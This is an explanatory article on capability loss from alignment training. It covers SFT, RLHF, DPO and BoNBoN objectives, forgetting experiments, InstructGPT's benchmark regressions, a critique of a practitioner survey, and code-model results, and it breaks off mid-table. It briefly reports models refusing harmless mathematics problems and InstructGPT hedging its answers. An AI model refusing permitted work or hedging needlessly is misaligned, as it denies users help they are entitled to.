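# Capability loss from alignment training, and how much weight practitioners give it

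## How alignment training works and why it can reduce ability

Alignment training fits a language model's behaviour to stated preferences, such as being helpful, refusing harmful requests or writing secure code. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model acquires most of its knowledge and skill. Alignment training usually makes a model far more useful, but it can also make the model worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this loss capability degradation. The alignment tax is a broader term for any drawback of making a system aligned, including extra computing, though for language models it mostly refers to ability lost in training.

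How much weight the risk of capability loss deserves depends on its size, whether a developer's usual tests would reveal it, and what it takes to prevent it. The risk comes from the training procedure itself.

### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, which is different from following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When prompted in French to write a short story about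 a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the base model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and related tasks and used roughly 13,000 prompts. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which responds to a request instead of continuing its text.

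Preference training then works from comparisons, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, give the example of a request for a function that handles user passwords. The preferred code hashes the password with a standard algorithm, so nobody can simply read it back from the stored value, while the rejected code appends the password to a plain text file.

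In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then fitted the scores to the rankings. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If one answer scores two points higher than the other, the probability that a person prefers it is 88%.

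Developers then train the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the data set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
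- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer, $\phi$ being the reward model's own weights. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and over the model's answers.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT.
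- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of that movement.

In words, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the language model may collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. The penalty also partly protects old abilities, but it is averaged over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If those are mostly English customer requests, a change in how the model translates French adds almost nothing to the penalty.

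RLHF requires a separate reward model and constant sampling from the language model. Rafailov and colleagues devised direct preference optimization (DPO) to avoid both. They started from a known result about the objective above. The model that maximises it gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to $x$ add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is expensive. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, however, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards matters. What remains can serve as a score for any answer, with the model in training in place of the ideal one:

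$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The score is positive when training has made the answer more probable than it was under the starting model, and negative when training has made it less probable. Developers then minimise the DPO loss directly on pairs of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

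Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs; the other symbols keep their meaning. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both scores are 0 and $\sigma(0)=0.5$, which means either answer is treated as equally likely to be preferred. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on each update.

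Neither formula contains a term for translation, arithmetic or any other skill that the preference data leave out, so it matters which model the training starts from. Sivapiran and Uddin distinguish between alignment that starts from a base model and alignment that starts from an instruction-tuned model. They expect the base model to adapt more readily, and the instruction-tuned model to give better answers from the start and change less. Further training can damage those better answers.

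### Three ways ability can fall

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measure the loss as

$$F(\pi_\theta)=C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

where $C$ is a model's average score on a set of general benchmarks that have nothing to do with the alignment data. If a model averages 62% before alignment and 60% after it, $F$ is two percentage points. A fall of that size can come about in at least three ways, and they differ in what it takes to get the ability back.

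The oldest explanation is that new training overwrites the weights that served an old skill. This is catastrophic forgetting, and it follows from the way networks learn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a single training step on new data $B$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

The weights at step $t$ are $\theta_t$. $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the model's error on the new data, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_B$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The formula does not include the old data, so a step can increase the model's error on them.

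In a classic 1989 demonstration, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involve the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on sums that involve the number two, and after a single round it no longer answered the old sums properly. In a companion experiment with word lists, the network forgot the first list when it was trained on two lists in sequence, but learned both when it was trained on them together.

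Some preference pairs change the model's weights more than others. Kim and colleagues point to pairs in which the starting model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the preferred one, since reversing that order takes large changes. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin also change the weights, though the model has little left to learn from them. A large difference in length between the two answers also makes the update larger, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs by margin and trained on each group separately, forgetting rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 0.84 in the fourth. This increase fits the theory, though all of these losses are under one point.

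A model can also retain a skill in its weights but no longer use it when given the usual prompt. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as their dates of birth. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

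To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from those first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of the new training, which means that most of the apparent forgetting was a loss of access to facts still stored in the model.

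Why would access fail so suddenly? Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace it to a shift that all the old facts undergo together. Inside the network, each question about a person becomes a list of numbers, its hidden state, and the inputs for different people share a common component. Training on new facts pushes along that component, and in a simplified model the old states move according to

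$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

where $h_a$ is the hidden state of an old fact, the dot marks its rate of change, $\alpha$ is the strength of the shared component, and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Every old state moves in the same direction, so the differences between them, which encode who was born where, stay nearly intact. The last layer of the network meanwhile comes to favour the kind of answer that the new facts have, and the old answers lose out.

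In some of their experiments, recall of the old facts partly recovered after the collapse. Because a normalisation layer kept the hidden states at a fixed size, the shared shift became an obstacle once the network had learned the new facts, and further training on those facts alone removed it. A slower, lasting decline followed as small changes specific to each fact accumulated. A single training run can therefore cause both reversible and lasting loss.

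These experiments are only indirectly relevant to alignment training, since both teams studied recall of facts after training on other facts and neither used human preferences. They do show that a steep fall in a score is weak evidence of the irreversible erasure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes.

Finally, a model may decline to give an answer it could give, or give it in a form that a test does not accept. In one example from DROP, a benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues used, the model has to read a passage listing the share of a city's population in each age band and name the second-largest group. The expected answer is "25 to 44". The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's words that match the expected answer with the share of the expected words that the model produced. Suppose a model replies "People aged 25 to 44 came second". Three of its seven words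 match and all three expected words are there, so F1 is 0.6 instead of 1, even though the reply gives the reader the same information. Ouyang and colleagues also cut every sampled answer at the first line break, so a model that opened with a line of pleasantries would have scored close to zero.

Preference training can encourage hedging. The largest InstructGPT model was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It began with "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen" and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

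Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their tests in *CapTrack*. They measure separately what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default (whether it answers at all, and at what length), and how reliably it follows instructions on matters such as format and tool use. They define forgetting broadly, as harmful drift in any of these, and add that some changes are trade-offs whose value depends on the application. A developer whose software parses the model's output will find a broken format as damaging as a missing skill, while someone chatting with the model may never notice it.

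### InstructGPT, the first well-known case

Ouyang and colleagues reported an alignment tax in the March 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT. They applied SFT and RLHF to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. Their main measure of success was which model's output labelers preferred. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3. RLHF on the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining.

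Scores on several public benchmarks still fell. Ouyang and colleagues single out regressions on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a description) and French-to-English translation. The table gives the results for the largest models. "With examples" means that the prompt contained solved items, 4 for SQuAD and DROP and 15 for the others. Translation is scored in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation; SQuAD and DROP are scored in F1, here out of 100.

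| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (version 2) | no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD (version 2) | with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
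| French to English | no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF alone lowered the model's score by almost 18 points on SQuAD with examples in the prompt, and by more than 13 on translation. Some of the damage may predate the reinforcement learning, since the SFT model was already nearly 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP without examples. However, the SFT scores come from a longer training run than the one that produced the starting point for RLHF, so they don't show the same model at an earlier stage. The RLHF model did improve on a test of whether one passage implies another, scoring 71% with examples, compared with GPT-3's 61%.

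The remedy was to keep training on some of the original text. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text, $\log\pi_\theta(x)$ is the log probability the model assigns to a passage $x$ from it, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the term, set to 27.8 in the final models. The model therefore keeps training on text prediction while it learns to score well on the reward model, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network retained both word lists when it trained on them together. Mixing in pretraining data, at eight examples for every episode of reinforcement learning, doubled the training time.

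It recovered much of the lost performance. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, the SQuAD score with examples in the prompt matched GPT-3's, and translation with examples regained about three quarters of what it had lost. Labelers liked the resulting models about as well as before. Gaps remained in translation, in SQuAD without examples, and above all in DROP without examples, where the model regained only about two of the more than 14 points it had lost.

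The remaining gap on DROP shrank from twelve points to two when the prompt contained four solved items. Solved items show the model what sort of answer the test expects, so much of the loss probably came from answer format or from difficulty using an ability the model still had. This reasoning does not apply to translation, where examples narrowed the gap only from 4.6 points to 3.2. Ouyang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

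They also tried a simpler fix on the smallest model, raising the penalty for drift. At 100 times its default value, and with drift measured from GPT-3 itself, the penalty still failed to restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it cut the reward sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies to answers on customer prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers everything GPT-3 had learned from. Even with the pretraining mix, when they doubled the length of training for the smallest model, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and drifted slightly below.

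Methods and models have changed a great deal since then. Developers now usually follow SFT with several preference or reward stages, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that training with rewards from automatic correctness checks has become a prevailing method for models that reason at length before answering.

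### Refusals by design and faults in the service

A refusal does not count as a lost ability if the developer trained the model to refuse that request. InstructGPT gave tips when Ouyang and colleagues asked how to steal from a grocery store, because they had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training. If a later model is trained to refuse such requests and does so, the training has worked as intended. Thede and colleagues therefore track refusals of school mathematics problems separately from refusals of harmful requests. Training is usually meant to increase refusals of harmful requests, but a model that starts refusing mathematics problems has become worse. Refusals of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones are harder to classify, and whether they count as a loss depends on which preferences the developer meant to instil.

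Users also notice services getting worse for reasons unrelated to training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes poorer answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) traces the problems to three changes to the product around the model, whose weights had not changed. One of these changes lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium.

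Another of those changes made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, though it involved no training. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the company meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. To attribute a decline to alignment training, a tester has to run the weights from before and after that training on the same prompts, with the same software and settings. People who have access only to the finished product can rarely do that.

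## What practitioners say they weigh when they align a model

Developers who align a model must weigh the risk of losing ability against other considerations, such as cost and time. In January 2026, Sivapiran and Uddin asked 30 practitioners about these considerations as part of their study of models that write code. Respondents could choose from six factors, including "degradation risk". Sivapiran and Uddin published shares for four of the factors but not for degradation risk, so the view that practitioners rank it low is an inference from the missing figure.

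### The people who answered

Sivapiran and Uddin surveyed practitioners to find out whether the alignment pathway, the choice between starting from a base model or an instruction-tuned one, also matters to them. They report the survey in the discussion section of their paper, which they published at FSE 2026, a software engineering conference.

The researchers recruited respondents through snowball sampling. They approached personal contacts at companies that focus on this area, such as H2O, and those people invited others. The survey was open from 5 to 31 January and drew machine learning practitioners and software engineers from various organisations and several universities. Everyone read an online tutorial on aligning code models before answering the eight questions.

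Sixteen of the 30 had three to five years of relevant experience, for example in machine learning engineering. Only 14 (46.7%) had already fine-tuned and aligned a language model. The 16 who had not could only say what they would expect to weigh. Sivapiran and Uddin do not report the two groups' answers separately.

Twelve respondents (40%) called the choice of pathway very important, and 14 (46.7%) called it somewhat important. At least 12 of these 26 people had no hands-on experience of alignment. The tutorial may have been their main source of information, and people who have just read about a choice are likely to call it important. Ten respondents said they evaluate both starting points, depending on the use case. The other available answers were a single usual starting point and "not applicable". Sivapiran and Uddin take this as confirmation that the pathway is a real decision rather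 than a fixed habit, which seems true for a third of the respondents.

### Four factors with figures and two without

Sivapiran and Uddin then asked respondents to select all the factors that influence the choice of pathway. The table converts the published shares into numbers of people and adds a 95% interval for each.

| Factor | Share | Respondents (of 30) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 80% | 24 | 63 to 90% |
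| Compute resources | 73.3% | 22 | 56 to 86% |
| Time constraints | 53.3% | 16 | 36 to 70% |
| Expected improvement | 46.7% | 14 | 30 to 64% |
| Degradation risk | not reported | unknown | unknown |
| Prior experience | not reported | unknown | unknown |

The interval is the range of shares in a wider population that would be reasonably compatible with the answers of 30 people drawn from it at random. It comes from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

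$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the number of respondents, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For task requirements, $\hat p=0.8$ and $n=30$, which gives $0.766\pm0.139$, or about 63 to 90%.

These wide ranges are still too narrow because the survey used a snowball sample. People tend to invite colleagues who do similar work under similar conditions, so the 30 answers carry less information than 30 independent ones would. If they were equivalent to 15 independent answers, the interval for task requirements would run from about 55 to 93%. No formula can correct for the absence of people the invitations never reached.

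The order of the top two factors, task requirements and compute, depends on two respondents, so the survey can't establish which matters to more people. The gap between task requirements and expected improvement is ten respondents, which is less likely to be chance. It is reasonably safe to say that most people in this circle consider the task and the available compute.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, describes the same survey, with the same questionnaire and the same four shares. It too leaves out the shares for degradation risk and prior experience. Both texts state that a replication package contains the anonymised responses, so the two missing counts should be recoverable from it.

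There is some reason to guess that few practitioners ticked degradation. The published shares run from highest to lowest, and Sivapiran and Uddin call the four factors "key considerations", which suggests that they listed the most popular ones and left out the rest. They also had a motive to mention degradation if many people had ticked it, because three of the paper's nine recommendations concern managing that risk and support from practitioners would have strengthened them.

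However, the four published factors are also the first four in the questionnaire, in the same order, and degradation risk came fifth. Sivapiran and Uddin may simply have reported the start of the list. The order may also have affected the answers, because people who work through a checklist often favour the options near the top. Sivapiran and Uddin do not mention shuffling the options between respondents, which is the usual remedy.

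If degradation risk ranked below the four published factors, as guessed, or at most tied with the last of them, anywhere from 0 to 14 people could have ticked it. The published figures are therefore compatible with many practitioners considering the risk or almost none. If 13 people ticked it, the share was 43%, with an interval of 27 to 61%, which is practically level with expected improvement. If nobody did, the share in the wider population is probably below about 11%.

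### Ticking a factor is not ranking it

The shares measure how many respondents consider a factor at all, so even a complete set would not rank the factors by importance. Respondents ticked the four published factors 76 times in total, about 2.5 times per respondent, and each tick counted the same whether the factor was decisive or barely mattered.

If ten of the 30 respondents would never risk damaging a working model and the other 20 gave the matter no thought, degradation risk would get 33%, well below time constraints, even though it would be decisive for a third of the group. Compute could reach 73% because 22 people considered it a minor nuisance. Asking respondents to rank the factors, or to say how large a loss they would accept, would distinguish these cases.

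The question's wording further limits what the answers show, because respondents ticked the factors that influence their choice between two starting points. Someone who expects equal damage from both has no reason to tick degradation risk, however much it worries them. The options also overlap, since a respondent may count preserving old abilities as a task requirement.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter question than other surveys of people who build with language models. It covered AI agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. Twenty-nine practitioners with agents in production or pilot use ranked five groups of challenges. Eleven (38%) put core technical performance first, a group that covers reliability, scalability, speed and limits on computing resources. Only one put transparency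 and governance first. Pan and colleagues caution that a low rank means a lower priority relative to the other challenges, and that the problem may still be unsolved and important. The groups are also broad, and a group that covers more problems has more chances to be ranked first. None of the groups explicitly includes ability lost in training.

Limiting the number of answers also makes people choose. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presented a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners that asked 1,048 people for their top three considerations in choosing a model for production. Accuracy or quality came first at 67%, followed by cost and agentic capabilities such as tool use, at 53% each. Only 20% named reliability or uptime, which is surprisingly low given that every production system needs it.

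Yaron suggests that reliability has become a threshold. Nobody would accept an unreliable model, but once all the candidates are reliable enough, buyers choose among them on other grounds, and reliability drops out of the top three. The survey did not test this hypothesis. Teams might treat degradation the same way, rejecting any aligned model that fails their old tests and then choosing among the rest by cost and improvement. They might also run no such tests. Sivapiran and Uddin did not publish a share for degradation, and a low one would not show that practitioners are careless, because either practice could produce it.

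### The production scenario

Sivapiran and Uddin also asked their respondents to choose between two aligned models for production use. Option A had a 40% relative improvement in security, compliance and readability, and reached 80% overall. Option B had a 5% relative improvement and reached 85% overall, with standard code quality. The researchers modelled A on alignment that starts from a base model and B on alignment that starts from an instruction-tuned one.

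Relative improvement compares the gain with the starting score:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{P_{\mathrm{final}}-P_{\mathrm{baseline}}}{P_{\mathrm{baseline}}}\times 100\%$$

$P_{\mathrm{baseline}}$ is the score before alignment, and $P_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the score after. If the percentages in each option refer to a single score, model A's score rose from about 57% to 80%, and model B's from about 81% to 85%.

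Fourteen respondents (46.7%) chose option A. Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that practitioners value large relative gains in security and compliance even if they mean lower absolute performance, and that this validates the paper's emphasis on reporting both relative and absolute figures.

The data give this conclusion little support. The questionnaire lists only two options, so if everyone answered, a majority of 16 people preferred B, the option with the higher overall score. The interval of 30 to 64% is also consistent with an evenly split population.

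The scenario also has a design flaw. The two models differ in relative gain, overall score and the kind of quality that alignment improved. A respondent who picked A may have wanted secure code and not cared about the 40%. That would be sensible, because users experience a deployed model's final quality, not how much it improved. To test whether relative improvement matters in itself, Sivapiran and Uddin would have had to hold the overall score and the kind of quality constant.

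Answers to a more direct question give Sivapiran and Uddin better support for reporting both relative improvement and absolute performance. When asked which measure they prioritise, half of respondents (15) chose relative improvement and 40% (12) chose absolute performance. The difference of three people is too small to show which is more popular, but both clearly have support. Sivapiran and Uddin's own experiments also give a good reason to report both. One model's code quality improved by 75%, but its score rose only from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale, so it was still a very poor model by that measure.

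None of this measures how people feel about capability degradation. Model A scores lower than model B but higher than it did before its own alignment, so nothing in the description indicates that either model lost an ability. Respondents who chose A accepted a less capable alternative, not damage to a working model. To measure tolerance for degradation, a survey would have to offer a choice between leaving a model as it is and aligning it to write more secure code but losing, say, three points on tests of whether the code works. Varying the size of that loss would show how much people are willing to accept.

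### What other studies of practitioners asked

The evidence on how much weight practitioners give to degradation comes from one small survey, and the relevant figure is missing. The closest recent surveys and interview studies asked about other things, but they help explain who faces the risk and what else occupies people who build with language models.

Many practitioners never change a model's weights. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and 14 of them used models as supplied, without adding SFT or reinforcement learning. Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Five teams used SFT, three of them only for enterprise clients that had suitable data and could justify the cost. One team, which worked on scientific discovery, used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

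The teams that avoided training said that it takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it, at considerable cost, when the supplier releases a new version of the model. Pan and colleagues do not list loss of ability among these reasons. Interviews have one advantage over checklists in showing what people worry about, because teams have to raise the subject themselves. But these interviews covered the design of whole systems, and a team that does no training has little reason to think about what training might damage.

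The same teams do worry about another source of regressions, which is switching models. Prompts, tests and surrounding software come to depend on how a particular model behaves, so a newer, more capable one can break a working system. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside its replacement. They notice when a change in the model harms their product.

Estimates of how many practitioners train models vary with the question asked. In Yaron's survey, 17% used open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that their own team had fine-tuned, and 48% had no software pipeline for fine-tuning. A year earlier, 41% of respondents to a survey by the same firm, Amplify Partners, said they fine-tuned the models they used. The difference does not necessarily mean a steep decline, because the 17% excludes anyone who fine-tunes a closed model through its supplier's service.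 DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a survey from 2025 and 2026 by an online community for data professionals, puts the share at 29% but does not report the number of respondents.

Fine-tuning also covers more than alignment training. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own product manuals is adding knowledge and may have no preferences to instil. The number of practitioners who align models themselves is probably smaller than any of these figures, and for the rest, degradation is the supplier's concern. This is consistent with Yaron's respondents, of whom 23% were founders or chief technology officers and only 5% were research scientists, research engineers or machine learning engineers. Most were customers choosing among finished models, so their priorities are a poor guide to those of people who train models.

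Cost ranks near the top of every list that includes it. In the DataTalks.Club survey, 55% of respondents named cost and compute as a challenge, and a high share of Sivapiran and Uddin's respondents also named compute. The most common challenge in the DataTalks.Club survey was evaluation and reliability, at 79%. That category might include the fear that a model has become worse without anyone noticing, but it also includes every other doubt about whether a model's answers are correct. Respondents could not select the loss of abilities in training because the survey did not list it as a separate challenge.

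Two studies interviewed practitioners who work with language models, but not about what they weigh when they align one. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on language models. The sample was deliberately limited to people who write prompts and integrate existing models, and excluded those who do research on the models themselves. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) includes interviews with 11 people who fine-tune, customise or deploy language models. They are close to the population that matters here, but the interviews were about faults and missing features in the software libraries used for this work.

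Evidence of concern is clearer in technical writing. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes how a team at Google adapted the company's Gemini model to its internal software work, using a proprietary data set of about a trillion tokens. One of the team's five evaluation questions was what regressions the specialised model showed and how to reduce them. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a review by Rao, Zhao and colleagues of research on developing these models, lists catastrophic forgetting among the difficulties that set this work apart from ordinary software engineering.

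Specialists know about the risk, and at least one well-resourced team looked for it, but neither work shows how common such checks are. Google has the resources to train on a trillion tokens and compare the result with the original model, while most of Sivapiran and Uddin's respondents named compute as a constraint. A team with little time and compute might share Google's concern and still skip the comparison.

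Surveys are poorly suited to detecting such a difference between what practitioners say concerns them and what they do. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an observational study of a development team, points out that most research on how people build with language models relies on recollection or aggregated data, which gives limited insight into how teams reach decisions in context. For alignment, the relevant decision is whether to release a newly trained model. An observer could record which of the model's earlier abilities the team tested, how large a drop it found, and whether the drop changed the team's mind.

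## The case that practitioners give the risk too little weight

The best evidence for giving capability loss more weight comes from the training experiments that Sivapiran and Uddin ran alongside their survey. When they aligned instruction-tuned code models, scores on tests of whether the code worked fell more often than they rose, and models that got worse in the first stage of training seldom recovered fully. A developer who considers only the task and the available compute could therefore make a good model worse. A direct count of the scores supports the central finding, although some of the published figures exaggerate the danger and others contradict each other.

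### How the experiments worked

Sivapiran and Uddin worked with the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and CodeLlama-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and DeepSeek-Coder in two sizes, 1.3B and 7B. The "B" stands for billions of weights. Llama-3 is a general-purpose model, while the others specialise in code.

The preference pairs came from the models themselves. A model wrote programming tasks based on functions in a public collection of source code, then wrote several answers to each task. The researchers ran the answers and randomly picked one that passed its tests as the preferred answer and one that failed as the rejected answer. They built separate sets of pairs for code quality, with prompts about following instructions, readability, efficiency, style and explanation. Each set had about 31,000 to 73,000 pairs.

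Every model first went through about 120,000 steps of SFT on the preferred answers. The researchers then trained one version further with DPO and another with a method called BoNBoN.

To test whether the code works, they used HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, and 378 basic problems from MBPP. Both have a stricter "plus" version that runs many more tests on each answer. The score is the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. EvalPerf measures how many solutions are as efficient as a reference solution, and EvoEval contains 828 altered versions of existing problems, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. For code quality they used CODAL, in which another language model, GPT-3.5, rates answers to 500 problems on a ten-point scale.

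### BoNBoN

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This works well but multiplies the compute needed for every request. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) therefore trained a model to produce such answers at the first attempt, in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

They had a theoretical reason to imitate best-of-n. Its answer beats a single ordinary answer with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 89% for $n=8$, and its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.2. Gui and colleagues proved that no other policy at the same divergence can win noticeably more often: the gap is always less than one percentage point. The loss that trains the model to imitate it has two parts:

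$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{b}\mid x)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{b}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{v}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{b}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{v}\mid x)}-m_n\Big)^2\Big]$$

- $y_b$ is the best of the $n$ answers to prompt $x$, and $y_v$ is the worst.
- As in DPO, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model.
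- $m_n=(n-1)\big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\big)$ is the margin by which training should raise the best answer over the worst. It is 1 for $n=2$ and about 18 for $n=8$.
- $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Gui and colleagues used 0.005, which made their contributions roughly equal.

The first part is ordinary SFT on the best answers. The second part, a preference loss called IPO, resembles DPO but aims for a fixed margin between the better and worse answers instead of an ever larger one. On its own, IPO would let the model lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worse one fell further. In practice, this shifted probability towards very long answers, and the SFT part prevents that shift.

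Gui and colleagues report that BoNBoN barely affects behaviour outside its target. They tested it on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, measuring KL divergence and answer length. Rival methods with similar win rates nearly doubled answer length. Gui and colleagues did not test coding or mathematics, so their result does not show that BoNBoN preserves those abilities. Their theory also assumes that no two answers earn the same reward, whereas Sivapiran and Uddin graded answers only as pass or fail, so answers could tie.

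### What happened to the instruction-tuned models

The table converts the HumanEval scores of the instruction-tuned models into problems solved.

| Instruction-tuned model | Before | After SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 140 | 141 | 140 | 140 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 67 | 61 | 59 |
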